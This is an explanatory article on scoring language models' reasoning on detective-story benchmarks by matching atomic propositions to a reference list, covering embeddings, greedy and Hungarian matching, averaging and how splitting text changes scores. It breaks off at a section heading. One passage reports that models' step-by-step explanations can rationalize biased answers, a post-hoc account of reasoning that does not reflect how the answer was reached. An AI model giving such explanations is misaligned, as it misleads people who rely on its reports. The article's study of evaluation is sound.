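# Scoring a model's stated reasoning by matching atomic propositions to a reference

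## Background: what it means to score an explanation

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Marking only the final answer takes the least effort, because a program can compare a letter or a name with the key. Some research groups also mark the prose a model writes to support its answer. One method splits this prose into short statements that each make a single claim, compares them with a list of statements that a good answer should contain, and reports the share of the list that was matched. *Self-Awareness before Action* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents the reasoning system SABA, applies this scoring to the motives and methods of fictional crimes. *EVAR* (Liu, Ji and Ping, 2026) applies it to the supporting evidence as well.

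### Detective stories as test material

The model gets a complete story and a question, usually who did it, and cannot interview anybody or look anything up. It has to find the clues among red herrings throughout the text and fit them together. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), a computational study of crime fiction, describes clues as details that should not be fully interpreted until the resolution, which then ties each of them to the crime. The study also contrasts two stock figures of the genre, the gullible detective and the brilliant one. Both may accuse the same person, but the gullible detective jumps to a conclusion from a few clues, while the brilliant detective's explanation accounts for all of them.

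Fan and colleagues use 31 cases, 28 of them from "5-Minute Mystery", a website where amateur and professional writers post short whodunnits. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) uses 191 puzzles from the same site. These puzzles are about 1,200 words long and have around four suspects, one of them guilty. Near the end, a character typically announces that they have solved the case, and the reader picks a suspect from a list. Each puzzle's writer also supplied a solution, 265 words long on average, in which that character explains the reasoning. For scoring, the reference solution needs a more regular structure that states the culprit, the motive, the method and the clues that support them.

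A small invented case shows the parts. Holt, the registrar of a museum, dies of poison. The suspects are Marsh, who is the curator, a conservator, a night guard and an art dealer. According to the reference solution Marsh did it, by putting poison in Holt's tea. The reference gives the motive in three statements:

- R1: "Marsh had been selling forged paintings"
- R2: "Holt had discovered the forgeries"
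- R3: "Marsh feared that Holt would report him"

It also lists two clues. A key-card record shows that Marsh's card opened the staff kitchen the evening before Holt died, and the next morning Holt's tea tin was on a different shelf. Both clues concern how the poison reached Holt, not forgery, so support for the motive must come from elsewhere in the story.

A model reads the story and names Marsh. The part of its answer that deals with the motive, already split into single claims, goes:

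- P1: "Holt found out that Marsh was selling fakes"
- P2: "Marsh sold forged pictures"
- P3: "Marsh wanted to silence Holt"

A human marker would probably be satisfied with this explanation, even though its wording differs from the reference throughout and its propositions do not match the reference's one to one. For example, P1 contains the substance of R2 and, in passing, of R1, while P3 describes an aim where R3 describes a fear.

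### Why the right name is weak evidence

A model that picks one of four suspects at random will pick Marsh one time in four. Del and Fishel's collection has 160 puzzles with four options, 30 with five and one with three, so random guessing should get about 46 of the 191 right, or 24%. Human visitors to the site average 47% on their first attempt.

A correct answer is stronger evidence that a model solved the case when the model's accuracy is further above that floor. Suppose, crudely, that a model either solves a case or guesses blindly. If it solves a share *s* of the cases and guesses right with probability *g*, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*. GPT-4 scored 38% in Del and Fishel's test, so *s* is about 18%, and slightly more than half of its correct answers would be luck. Models have improved a great deal since. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a suite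 of 27 datasets on inferring explanations from evidence, reports 73.3% for the best language model on a sample of 50 True Detective puzzles. By the same formula, about one in nine of that model's correct answers would be luck.

A model that doesn't guess blindly can still be right without solving the mystery. It might rule out two suspects on good grounds and pick at random between the others, or rely on the conventions of the genre. It may also have seen the puzzle in training, since the website has published its mysteries for more than a decade. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, a benchmark built on a detective board game, list such data leakage among the common problems of reasoning benchmarks. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish any of these cases from sound reasoning.

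Flawed reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for 15% of 80. It multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gets the product wrong as well (80 × 0.2 is 16) and arrives at the correct answer, 12. Advani had three language models grade the written steps of three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. The graders gave each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and a trace counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8, so a two-step trace was flawed if one step got 0.5. The three models are also old by now. The figures are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model is right for bad reasons, but they do show that models can often reach right answers through unsound reasoning.

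Salimi and colleagues studied newer models and measured what share of the observations in a problem a model's written reasoning used. Averaged over three models, the share was 72% when the answer was correct and 61% when it was wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but small, so the correctness of an answer is a weak guide to how much of the evidence the reasoning used. Another language model did the counting, and they did not systematically check its quality.

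So there is good reason to score the explanation itself. This is difficult because an explanation is free text, and two good ones may have almost no sentences in common.

### The terms of the trade

An *atomic proposition* is a short statement that makes one claim and that a reader can judge true or false on its own. "Holt drank the tea and died" contains two of them. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to infer explanations, gives a medical example in which "headache and vomiting" becomes two items. Other papers use the terms "atomic claim" or "atomic fact", and splitting a text into such statements is called *decomposition*.

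To compare propositions by meaning, a program first turns each one into an *embedding*, which is a vector, or list of numbers. A trained encoder assigns these vectors so that texts used in similar ways have vectors that are close together. Fan and colleagues use an encoder that produces 384 numbers for every text. "The vicar caught the last train" and "The clergyman took the final train" should get similar vectors, and "Butter is cheaper this week" a rather different one.

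*Cosine similarity* measures how close two embeddings *u* and *v* are. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors that point the same way have the maximum similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

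*Precision* and *recall* divide the number of correct items by different totals. Suppose six guests attended a dinner, and a witness names four people, three of whom were there. The witness's precision is 3/4, the share of the named people who attended. The recall is 3/6, the share of the guests whom the witness named. A witness who named hundreds of people, including all six guests, would have a recall of 1 but very low precision. A witness who named one guest and nobody else would have a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/6.

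One statement *entails* another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Marsh sold three forged paintings" entails "Marsh sold a forged painting", but not the reverse. Leelawat and Griffin describe the standard test, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Unlike entailment, cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping *u* and *v* leaves the number unchanged.

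### An older problem: marking summaries

Researchers on automatic summarization met the same problem twenty years earlier. At the Document Understanding Conference, which evaluated summarization systems, judges compared each summary with a single human-written one. Nenkova and Passonneau pointed out in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) that human summaries could score as low as 0.1 under this procedure and machine summaries as high as 0.5. People who summarize the same articles choose different things to say, and they lose points for those differences when their summaries are compared with a single reference.

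To fix this, they collected several human summaries and looked for *summary content units*, pieces of content no bigger than a clause that one or more of the summaries express. For example, four sentences from four summaries state that two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit gets a weight of 4. Three of the sentences also place the indictment in 1991, so that unit gets a weight of 3. Sorted by weight, the units form a pyramid, with few at the top and many at the bottom. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. If a pyramid had two units of weight 4, a summary with one of those and one of weight 3 would score 7/8.

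Later measures of factual precision use a unit similar to the pyramid method's. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a widely used measure, defines an atomic fact as a short sentence with one piece of information, "similar to summarization content units". *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), an open-source version of that measure, draws the same connection.

The recall scores for detective stories drop two features of the 2004 method. They weight every reference proposition equally, so in the museum case Marsh's fear of a report counts as much as the forgeries that gave rise to it. They also use one reference list instead of several human references. A single list is easier to defend for a whodunnit than for a summary, because the story's author has settled who did it, but it is less clear how many statements a motive takes, and which ones. Nenkova and Passonneau found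 34 to 40 distinct units across four 100-word summaries and about 60 across ten, and concluded that a stable score needed at least five summaries. R1 to R3 may therefore not cover everything a sensible reader could say about Marsh's motive.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

*Correctness* concerns the answer alone. The model named Marsh, and Marsh did it.

*Agreement with a reference* is how closely the model's explanation matches the benchmark authors' list, so a scorer can measure it without reading the story. A model gets no credit for a valid point the authors left out, but it does get credit for giving a dubious motive they included.

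A claim is *grounded* when the supplied evidence, here the story, supports it. The key-card record supports "Marsh's card opened the kitchen that evening", but "Marsh had gambling debts" is ungrounded unless a passage in the story supports it, and P2 likewise needs a passage about the paintings. Liu and colleagues measure groundedness separately from agreement, which is useful because an answer can cover most of the reference while adding speculation, or avoid unsupported claims by omitting most of the solution. They call the property "faithfulness", a word other researchers use for something different. *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark on finding evidence in a single author's writings, also separates evidence from answers, and the instructions to its automatic judge include a warning against conflating answer correctness with evidence quality.

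A claim can also be grounded in the story without supporting the model's explanation. A model that writes "the tea tin had moved" has repeated a true detail of the story but not yet used it in its reasoning. The scoring rules in *CEDAR-GRPO* therefore give no credit for restating a detail, and count it as addressed only if the written reasoning clearly and logically links it to the chosen explanation.

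An explanation has *causal faithfulness* if it reports what actually produced the model's answer. Suppose the model chose Marsh because curators tend to be guilty in museum mysteries, and composed P1 to P3 afterwards. The answer would be correct, and the three statements could agree with the reference and have support in the story, but they would still be false as an account of how the model reached its answer. Liu and colleagues point to real examples in 2023 work by Turpin and others, where models' step-by-step explanations rationalized biased answers.

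The form of a written explanation does not show how a model reached its answer. Salimi and colleagues print two correct solutions that the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave to a puzzle about a stolen baseball base. In one, the model accuses Mary Thornton in the first sentence and then argues the case against her. In the other, it goes through the borrowed keys, the display case and the oversized sweater before naming her at the end. The second looks more like detective work, but the order of the sentences does not record the order in which the model computed anything. Salimi and colleagues therefore treat such traces as outputs to analyze, not as a view of the internal process.

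## How the score is computed, step by step

Fan et al. and Liu et al. compute recall in broadly the same way. After the texts are split and embedded, a program compares every predicted proposition with every reference proposition, pairs some of them, and divides the number of pairs by the number of reference propositions. Peilin Liu is an author of both papers, and the later method seems to be a stricter and better documented revision of the earlier one.

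### The two published recipes

Fan and colleagues presented SABA in April 2026 and described its scoring in little more than a sentence. They split both the prediction and the reference into atomic propositions and embed these with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open encoder. They then match the propositions one to one at a threshold of 0.5, using a greedy method that takes the best available pair at each step and never reconsiders it. They report separate recall scores for the motive and the modus operandi, or method. For the clues they report a "clue coverage rate", but they give no formula.

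Liu and colleagues followed in August 2026 with EVAR, and their appendix gives much more detail. GPT-5.5 extracts the propositions from the model's written answer without being told which system wrote it. Each proposition has one of three content types: intent (the motive), action schema (roughly, the method) or supporting evidence. A second encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, embeds the propositions, and the program computes the cosine similarity between every predicted proposition and every reference proposition of the same type.

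Pairs that reach the threshold of 0.8 become candidates. The program goes through the candidates from the most similar to the least, and accepts a pair only if neither of its propositions already has a partner. The score is then

Recall = match(*P̂*, *P*) / |*P*|

where *P̂* is the set of predicted propositions, *P* is the set of reference propositions, match(*P̂*, *P*) is the number of accepted pairs, and |*P*| is the number of reference propositions. The number of predicted propositions does not appear in the formula, so extra claims cost nothing. Liu and colleagues count unsupported claims separately.

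| Step | SABA | EVAR |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer | unspecified | GPT-5.5 with fixed prompts |
| Reference propositions | split from a reference text | gold annotations, annotators unspecified |
| Encoder | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Order of matching | greedy, order unspecified | greedy, descending similarity |
| Averaging over cases | unspecified | pooled |
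| Ties, and similarities exactly at the threshold | unspecified | unspecified |

The missing tie-breaking rule should rarely matter, because an encoder's similarities run to many decimal places and are unlikely to tie exactly. It is more serious that neither paper prints its prompts, because they determine what counts as one proposition. The order of matching matters too, and by "greedy" Fan and colleagues could mean either of two procedures. *ApproxJoin* (2025), a paper on finding similar sets in databases, uses the word for the procedure in EVAR, which sorts all pairs by weight and adds each one that doesn't conflict with an earlier choice. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, use it for a program that goes through one list in order and gives each item the best partner still available.

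Embeddings keep the amount of computation low. As Wullschleger and colleagues explain, the encoder runs once per text, while a model that reads two texts together must run once per pair. With eleven propositions on each side, that is 22 runs instead of 121.

How propositions are sorted into content types also affects the score. In the museum case, P1 ("Holt found out that Marsh was selling fakes") belongs to the motive, but GPT-5.5 might reasonably classify it as evidence, since Holt's discovery is a fact of the story. The program would then not compare P1 with R2 ("Holt had discovered the forgeries"), however similar they are.

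A length limit could also matter. Liu and colleagues limit each answer to 512 tokens, or very roughly 380 English words, which must include a probability for every suspect. Their hardest stories have 13.4 annotated clues on average. A model can probably mention them all and still explain the motive and method if it is concise.

### The museum case at both thresholds

The table gives a similarity for each pair of motive propositions in the museum case. All the values are invented.

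| | R1: "Marsh had been selling forged paintings" | R2: "Holt had discovered the forgeries" | R3: "Marsh feared that Holt would report him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: "Holt found out that Marsh was selling fakes" | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| P2: "Marsh sold forged pictures" | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| P3: "Marsh wanted to silence Holt" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

At a threshold of 0.8 there are three candidates. Greedy matching in descending order goes as follows:

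1. P1 and R1 (0.86). Both are free, so the program accepts the pair.
2. P1 and R2 (0.82). P1 already has a partner, so the program rejects the pair.
3. P2 and R1 (0.81). R1 already has a partner, so the program rejects the pair.

One reference proposition out of three has a match, and recall is 1/3. R3 never had a chance, because its best similarity is 0.58.

P2 states R1 almost word for word, but it is left unmatched because P1 was paired with R1 first. If the program instead pairs P1 with R2 and P2 with R1, both pairs pass the threshold and recall is 2/3. That is the highest recall possible at this threshold, since R3 has no candidate, and it is also the pairing a human reader would choose.

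At a threshold of 0.5 there are two more candidates, and the same procedure takes five steps:

1. P1 and R1 (0.86): accept.
2. P1 and R2 (0.82): reject, because P1 has a partner.
3. P2 and R1 (0.81): reject, because R1 has a partner.
4. P2 and R2 (0.62): accept.
5. P3 and R3 (0.58): accept.

Recall is now 3/3. But the fourth step pairs "Marsh sold forged pictures" with "Holt had discovered the forgeries", which is a different claim. The answer does include Holt's discovery in P1, so the total happens to be reasonable. But the program would have given the same credit to an answer that mentioned the forgeries twice without saying that Holt knew about them.

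So the same answer scores 1/3, 2/3 or 3/3, depending on the threshold and the matching rule. The example keeps the similarities fixed to isolate the effect of these two choices. The real difference between SABA and EVAR is harder to predict, because their encoders would also assign different similarities to the same pairs. The example doesn't show whether 0.5 or 0.8 is a sound threshold for these encoders.

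Greedy matching can also lower the score when a proposition matches the reference more closely. If the similarity between P1 and R1 were 0.78 instead of 0.86, it would fall below the 0.8 threshold. The program would then match P1 with R2 first, leave R1 for P2, and report 2/3. The original score is lower because the program matches P1 with R1 first, which makes R1 unavailable to P2.

With the item-by-item version of greedy matching, the order of the list also matters. At the 0.8 threshold, if the program starts with P1, it matches P1 to R1 and recall is 1/3. If it starts with P2, it matches P2 to R1 and P1 to R2, and recall is 2/3. A model could thus gain a third of the available credit by swapping two sentences. At 0.5, every order gives 3/3 in this example, so the ambiguity in Fan and colleagues' description doesn't affect the score here, though it could in other cases.

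### How much greedy matching can lose

In the museum case at 0.8, greedy matching finds one pair where two are possible. It always finds at least half as many pairs as possible. Besser and Poloczek (2015) give the short standard proof in *Greedy Matching*. They call a matching *maximal* if no more pairs can be added to it, and *maximum* if no other matching has more pairs. Greedy matching always produces a maximal matching because it rejects a candidate pair only when one of its propositions already has a partner.

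The greedy matching has at least half as many pairs as any maximum matching. Every pair in the maximum matching shares a proposition with some greedy pair, because otherwise the greedy program would have accepted it too. Each greedy pair contains two propositions, and each of them occurs in at most one pair of the maximum matching, so a greedy pair can share propositions with at most two of those pairs.

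The argument holds whatever order the program tries the candidates in, so it covers both meanings of "greedy", as long as the program ignores pairs below the threshold from the start. The bound also applies to a whole benchmark, because it holds for each case and therefore for their sum. A greedy recall of 0.4 could correspond to anything from 0.4 to 0.8 under the best possible matching. At 0.5 or above, the bound alone no longer rules out a perfect score.

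One standard way to find a maximum matching is to start from any matching and look for a chain of reassignments that adds a pair. In the museum case, P2 has no partner and could match R1. R1 is already matched to P1, but P1 could move to R2, which is free. The program makes both changes, which gives two pairs instead of one. The matching is maximum when no such chain remains.

A different greedy rule would also have worked here. MinGreedy, an algorithm from 1984, matches an item with the fewest possible partners left at each step. P2's only candidate is R1, so MinGreedy would match P2 first and leave R2 for P1. MinGreedy performed extremely well on random graphs in earlier experiments, but Besser and Poloczek proved that on the hardest inputs it too finds only about half of the maximum number of pairs.

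Two papers suggest that greedy matching rarely does worse than optimal matching in practice when the lists are short. *TS-Skill* (2026), a benchmark of questions about time series, matches predicted events with reference events, typically no more than ten per question. Greedy matching and the exact Hungarian algorithm gave the same result on every row of a development sample. Wullschleger and colleagues compare sets of free-text labels that two annotators gave to the same medical document. They construct an example in which greedy matching pairs "Fatigue" with "Asthenia" too early and gets an average similarity of 0.80, when 0.84 is possible. But in a brief test on their experiments with sets of labels, they found no significant difference between greedy and optimal matching.

 

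These results may not transfer to detective stories. Greedy matching loses a pair only when it accepts a pair in which each proposition had another candidate. *TS-Skill* also requires the labels of two events to agree, which removes many competing candidates before matching. Propositions about a crime nearly all mention the same few people and facts, so one prediction will often resemble several references, as P1 does. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how their scores would change under an exact matching.

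Exact matching with the Hungarian algorithm is fast enough for this task. According to Wullschleger and colleagues, who chose it for their main experiments, the number of steps grows with the cube of the list length, compared with the square for greedy matching. For a dozen propositions, that means roughly a couple of thousand elementary steps instead of a hundred. A single call to GPT-5.5 takes far more computation than either.

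### Maximizing similarity is not the same as maximizing matches

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The museum case has six ways to pair all three predictions with all three references, and their totals run from 1.32 to 2.21. The best one pairs P1 with R2, P2 with R1 and P3 with R3:

0.82 + 0.81 + 0.58 = 2.21

Greedy matching without a threshold would give a total of 0.86 + 0.62 + 0.58 = 2.06. The algorithm finds the best total without listing every complete pairing; two lists of ten have more than 3.6 million.

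If the program now applies the threshold of 0.8 to the best pairing, P3 and R3 drop out and recall is 2/3, the same as with maximum-size matching. The two methods do not always agree. Consider two predictions, A and B, and two references, X and Y, again with invented similarities:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The Hungarian algorithm chooses A–X and B–Y, which total 1.65, over A–Y and B–X, which total 1.62. The threshold then removes B–Y, at 0.70, so recall is 1/2. If the program applies the threshold before matching, it removes B–Y first. The algorithm then chooses A–Y and B–X, which both pass, and recall doubles to 2/2.

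Some benchmarks filter pairs after matching them. *VLM-SlideEval* (2025), which tests how well models read presentation slides, runs the Hungarian algorithm on all the elements of a slide and then discards the pairs that fail its threshold. Both members of a discarded pair count as unmatched, even if one had another acceptable partner.

Late filtering can even do worse than greedy matching. If the similarities to X and Y were instead 0.85 and 0.79 for A, and 0.79 and 0.10 for B, the highest total would come from A–Y and B–X (0.79 + 0.79 = 1.58). Neither pair reaches 0.8, so recall would be 0. Greedy matching would accept A–X at 0.85, for a recall of 1/2. The guarantee of at least half the maximum therefore does not extend to a Hungarian matching with a threshold applied at the end.

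Early filtering is better, but it can still miss matches if the program maximizes total similarity. At a threshold of 0.5, two pairs at 0.95 have a higher total (1.90) than three pairs at 0.55 (1.65), so the program may return two matches where three are possible. At a threshold of 0.8, the same problem arises only if five nearly perfect pairs outscore six that barely pass, which is much less likely.

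The solution is to give every pair that passes a weight of 1 and every other pair a weight of 0, so that the highest total weight equals the largest number of matches. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), which scores models on predicting the limitations of scientific papers, uses both these yes-or-no weights and graded ones. In its worked example, a model makes three predictions and the reference has four targets. One pair matches at the specific level and scores 1.0, another matches more loosely and scores 0.6, and a third shares only a category and scores 0.2. The graded recall is 1.8/4, or 0.45. A stricter recall counts only specific matches and is 1/4. For the strict score, the program computes a new matching with yes-or-no weights instead of reusing the graded one, which avoids the problem shown in the table above.

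Graded credit removes the sharp cutoff at the threshold, where a similarity of 0.81 earns a full point and 0.79 earns nothing. But with cosine similarity, it usually gives some credit to unrelated statements about the same people, because their similarity is rarely 0. In the museum case, P3 would earn 0.30 for a match with R1, even though it states no part of R1.

The divisor also has to be chosen carefully. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), a paper on discovering disinformation narratives, divides the total similarity of the Hungarian pairs by the length of the shorter list. On that measure, an answer containing only P1 would score 0.86, although two of the three references would be unmatched. Recall divides by the number of references, so the same answer could score at most 1/3.

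### What one-to-one matching prevents, and what it penalizes

A program could also drop one-to-one matching and pair each reference with its most similar prediction, even if another reference is paired with the same one. In the museum case, R1 is paired with P1 at 0.86, R2 with P1 at 0.82, and R3 with P3 at 0.58. Only R1 and R2 meet a threshold of 0.8, so recall is 2/3. The order of matching can't affect recall under this method, and raising a similarity score can't lower it.

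Shorter answers show the weakness. P1 alone would still score 2/3, and a broad sentence such as "Marsh killed Holt over the forgeries" might be similar enough to all three references to score 3/3, although it leaves out that Holt knew anything and that Marsh feared a report. Liu and colleagues use a one-to-one rule so that a single broad prediction doesn't earn credit for several distinct references and repeated paraphrases don't all match the same reference. *PulseBench-Tab* (Pandey, Manchkanti and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extracting tables from documents, also uses one-to-one matching to prevent double counting.

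The second danger, rewarding repetition, arises only if the program counts pairs. Suppose the answer contained "Marsh sold forged pictures" and "Marsh dealt in fakes", and both matched R1. That would make two pairs but only one recovered reference. A program that counts recovered references can therefore allow reuse without rewarding repetition, though it still has to handle the broad sentence.

An answer can also lose credit it deserves under the one-to-one rule. P1 covers both R1 and R2, and a human marker would credit both, but P1 can match only one of them. An answer with P1 and P3 but without P2 could therefore never score more than 2/3, whatever the threshold. An answer with *n* propositions of some type can recover at most *n* references of that type. EVAR's hardest stories average 13.4 annotated clues. If each clue makes one reference proposition, a model typically needs 13 or 14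 separate evidence statements to have a chance of full marks.

Liu and colleagues sensibly apply the same encoder, threshold and matching rule to every system, so that differences in score come from the answers. The rule still isn't neutral, because a system that tends to combine two points in one statement will lose more credit than one that states each point separately, unless GPT-5.5 separates the combined points first.

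*A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (Chen, Gantt and colleagues, 2023) describes a large family of scores as a similarity function, a constraint on which items may match, and a divisor. The constraint can allow each item one partner, allow several partners for items on one side only, or allow several on both sides. According to the paper, most scores use one-to-one constraints because systems usually try to produce one object for each object in the reference. It recommends a looser, one-sided constraint where the reference groups together what the system lists separately. The museum case has the reverse problem, since one prediction covers two references. In both cases, a one-to-one rule wrongly assumes that the two lists divide the content in the same way.

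*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does not make that assumption. In this benchmark, a model watches a first-person video and says what the person should do next and why. By default, several items can match the same counterpart, because free-text answers contain paraphrases, partial overlaps and harmless differences in how finely people divide an action. The paper also gives scores under one-to-one Hungarian matching for two models whose annotations were compared with human ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.553 to 0.505 and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 0.472 to 0.404, which widened the gap between them from 0.08 to 0.10. These scores combine several components, so they are not recalls, but they show that the stricter rule can lower one model's score more than another's.

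A benchmark can also allow reuse and report how much of it occurred. *From Repetition to Recognition* measures this with Collapse, the number of references minus the number of distinct predictions matched to them. In the museum case, three references are matched to two predictions, P1 and P3, so Collapse is 1. If all three were matched to the same broad sentence, it would be 2. Collapse doesn't distinguish a vague sentence from a rich one like P1, but a reader can use it to find cases to check.

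### From single cases to one number

A benchmark has to combine the recalls of many cases, and there are two common ways to do it. Suppose a model recovers 1 of 2 reference propositions in a short case and 9 of 10 in a long one. *Pooling*, or micro-averaging, adds up the matches and the references before it divides:

(1 + 9) / (2 + 10) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

*Per-case averaging*, or macro-averaging, computes a recall for each case and takes the mean:

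(0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70

Pooling gives every reference proposition the same weight, so the long case counts five times as much as the short one. Per-case averaging gives every case the same weight, so each proposition in the short case counts five times as much as one in the long case. The choice can reverse a ranking. In this invented comparison, system A leads under pooling and system B under per-case averaging:

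| | Short case | Long case | Pooled | Per-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1/2 | 9/10 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| System B | 2/2 | 7/10 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Liu and colleagues match propositions within each case, then sum the matches and the reference propositions over the evaluation set, separately for intent, action schema and evidence. This pooling has a practical advantage, because a case with no reference propositions of some type adds nothing to either sum, whereas its own recall would be 0/0. The disadvantage is that a case's influence depends on how many propositions the annotators wrote for it. An annotator who splits a motive into six statements instead of three doubles the weight of that motive.

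They also report results separately for easy, medium and complex stories, 100 of each, which limits the imbalance. Easy stories average 8.7 annotated clues, medium ones 10.9 and complex ones 13.4. If all 300 were pooled and each clue made one reference proposition, the complex stories would carry about 41% of the weight in the evidence score and the easy ones 26%.

*Where Research Ideation Begins* averages per paper instead, so a paper with many listed limitations counts no more than one with few. That seems the better choice for questions such as how well a model explains a typical case. Pooling measures the share of all required statements that the model recovered.

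Fan and colleagues do not say which average they use, and the choice could matter because their test set is small. Only 5 of their 31 cases are easy. Suppose the motives in those five cases contain 20 statements in total, and one of the motives has just two. If a model misses one of those two statements, its score on the easy cases drops by 10 percentage points under per-case averaging but by 5 under pooling.

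## Splitting text into atomic propositions, and how the split changes the score

A person or a program has to split the text into propositions before a scorer can match them. A competent splitter could turn the same paragraph about Marsh's motive into two statements or five. The score therefore depends on the splitter as well as the answer, because recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the reference list, and one-to-one matching caps the number of matches at the length of the predicted list.

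### What makes a good split

*Scalable and Domain-General Abstractive Proposition Segmentation* (Hosseini, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives five conditions for the split. Each proposition should be grammatical, state a single fact, make sense without the surrounding text, and be supported by that text. Together, the propositions should cover everything the text states. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) adds that propositions shouldn't overlap, because a splitter could otherwise pad its list with paraphrases.

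Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Marsh sold forged paintings, and Holt found out about them." A splitter that returned only "Marsh sold forged paintings" would leave out Holt's discovery, and one that returned "Marsh needed money" would add a claim the sentence doesn't make. "Holt found out about them" is unclear on its own, since a reader can't tell what "them" refers to. Listing both "Marsh sold forged paintings" and "Marsh dealt in fakes" would count one fact twice.

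Deciding what counts as a single fact is harder. "Marsh sold forged paintings" could be treated as one fact or split into two, that Marsh sold paintings and that the paintings were forged. In *CLATTER*, a method for detecting unsupported claims, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) say that long sub-claims are harder to check against a source, while a very fine split is more likely to distort or omit part of the original.

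Hosseini and colleagues test how finely a text has been split by comparing the resulting propositions with a human-written list. An entailment model scores each pair of propositions in both directions, and they keep the lower score. P1 ("Holt found out that Marsh was selling fakes") entails R2 ("Holt had discovered the forgeries"), but R2 doesn't entail P1, because R2 leaves open who sold them. P1 would therefore score low as a match for R2. The test is useful, but it assumes that the annotators chose the right level of detail, and other annotators might have chosen a different one.

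### A decomposition prompt, step by step

The SABA and EVAR papers don't print their prompts, but Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, print theirs in full. They use it to split short statements about photographs. Applied to the sentence "Marsh, the curator, poisoned Holt's tea because she had discovered that he was selling forged paintings", its five steps go roughly as follows:

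1. Check whether the claim is simple, and if so return it unchanged. This one isn't.
2. Break it into distinct claims. The candidates are that Marsh is the curator, that he poisoned Holt's tea, that she had discovered his trade, and that he was selling forged paintings.
3. Cover the full meaning without redundancy. The last candidate drops out, because Holt can only have discovered that Marsh was selling forgeries if he was.
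4. Keep names and replace unclear pronouns. The discovery becomes "Holt had discovered that Marsh was selling forged paintings".
5. Verify that each claim is clear, distinct and self-contained. The three that remain pass.

The result is "Marsh is the curator", "Marsh poisoned Holt's tea" and "Holt had discovered that Marsh was selling forged paintings". The word "because" is missing, although step 3 asks for the full meaning. One of the prompt's rules is to keep a clause whole if splitting it would distort its meaning. A model that applied this rule strictly would return only two propositions, the second being "Marsh poisoned Holt's tea because Holt had discovered that Marsh was selling forged paintings". Another rule forbids adding motivations, intentions or causes that the claim doesn't state, so the model may not write "Marsh was afraid", even if that seems obvious.

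Step 3 can lower recall even when the splitter follows its instructions. The split leaves one proposition that covers both R1 and R2, and like P1, it can earn only one of the two points.

Vethiappan and colleagues gave this prompt to Qwen2.5-32B, along with the four most similar examples from a hand-made pool of 50. One of the researchers then checked 100 splits. The model had added nothing in 98 of them and left nothing out in 96. Two smaller models added material about as rarely but covered everything in only 88 and 90 cases, so omission was the more common error. These texts were easy to split, though, because 63.6% of the statements in the test set contained just one fact. A model splitting an explanation of a murder has many more chances to make a mistake.

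### One answer, six scores

The effect of granularity is easiest to see if a strict human marker replaces the encoder. The marker accepts a pair only if the predicted proposition contains everything in the reference proposition, and the marker uses each proposition once. The answer is again "Marsh sold forged paintings, and Holt found out about them."

The benchmark's authors could write the motive as R1 to R3. They could also write it as two propositions:

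- "Marsh had been selling forged paintings"
- "Marsh feared that Holt, who had discovered the forgeries, would report him"

Or they could write it as five:

- "Marsh had been selling paintings"
- "The paintings were forged"
- "Holt had discovered the forgeries"
- "Marsh feared that somebody would report him"
- "Marsh expected any report to come from Holt"

Likewise, the splitter can divide the answer into two propositions (the sale of forged paintings and Holt's discovery) or into three by separating the sale from the forgery.

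| | Two references | Three references (R1 to R3) | Five references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer split into two | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Answer split into three | 0/2 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

The same sentence scores anything from 0 to 2/3 against the same motive. When the answer is split into three parts and the reference into two, no part of the answer is large enough to match a whole reference proposition. When the answer is split into two parts and the reference into five, the answer has too few propositions to match them all. An encoder would be less strict than this marker and might accept "Marsh sold paintings" as a match for R1, so real scores would probably vary less, but they would still vary.

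How the reference is split also determines how much each point counts. Suppose the reference describes the motive with *a* propositions about the forgeries and *b* about the fear of a report. An answer that fully covers the forgeries but omits the fear scores *a*/(*a* + *b*), provided the splitter divides the answer as finely as the reference. With one proposition for each, the score is 0.5. With four for the forgeries and one for the fear, it is 0.8, and with one for the forgeries and four for the fear, it is 0.2. The forgeries can therefore count four times as much as the fear just because they take four sentences to describe, even if nobody decided that they matter more.

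### When the two lists have different authors

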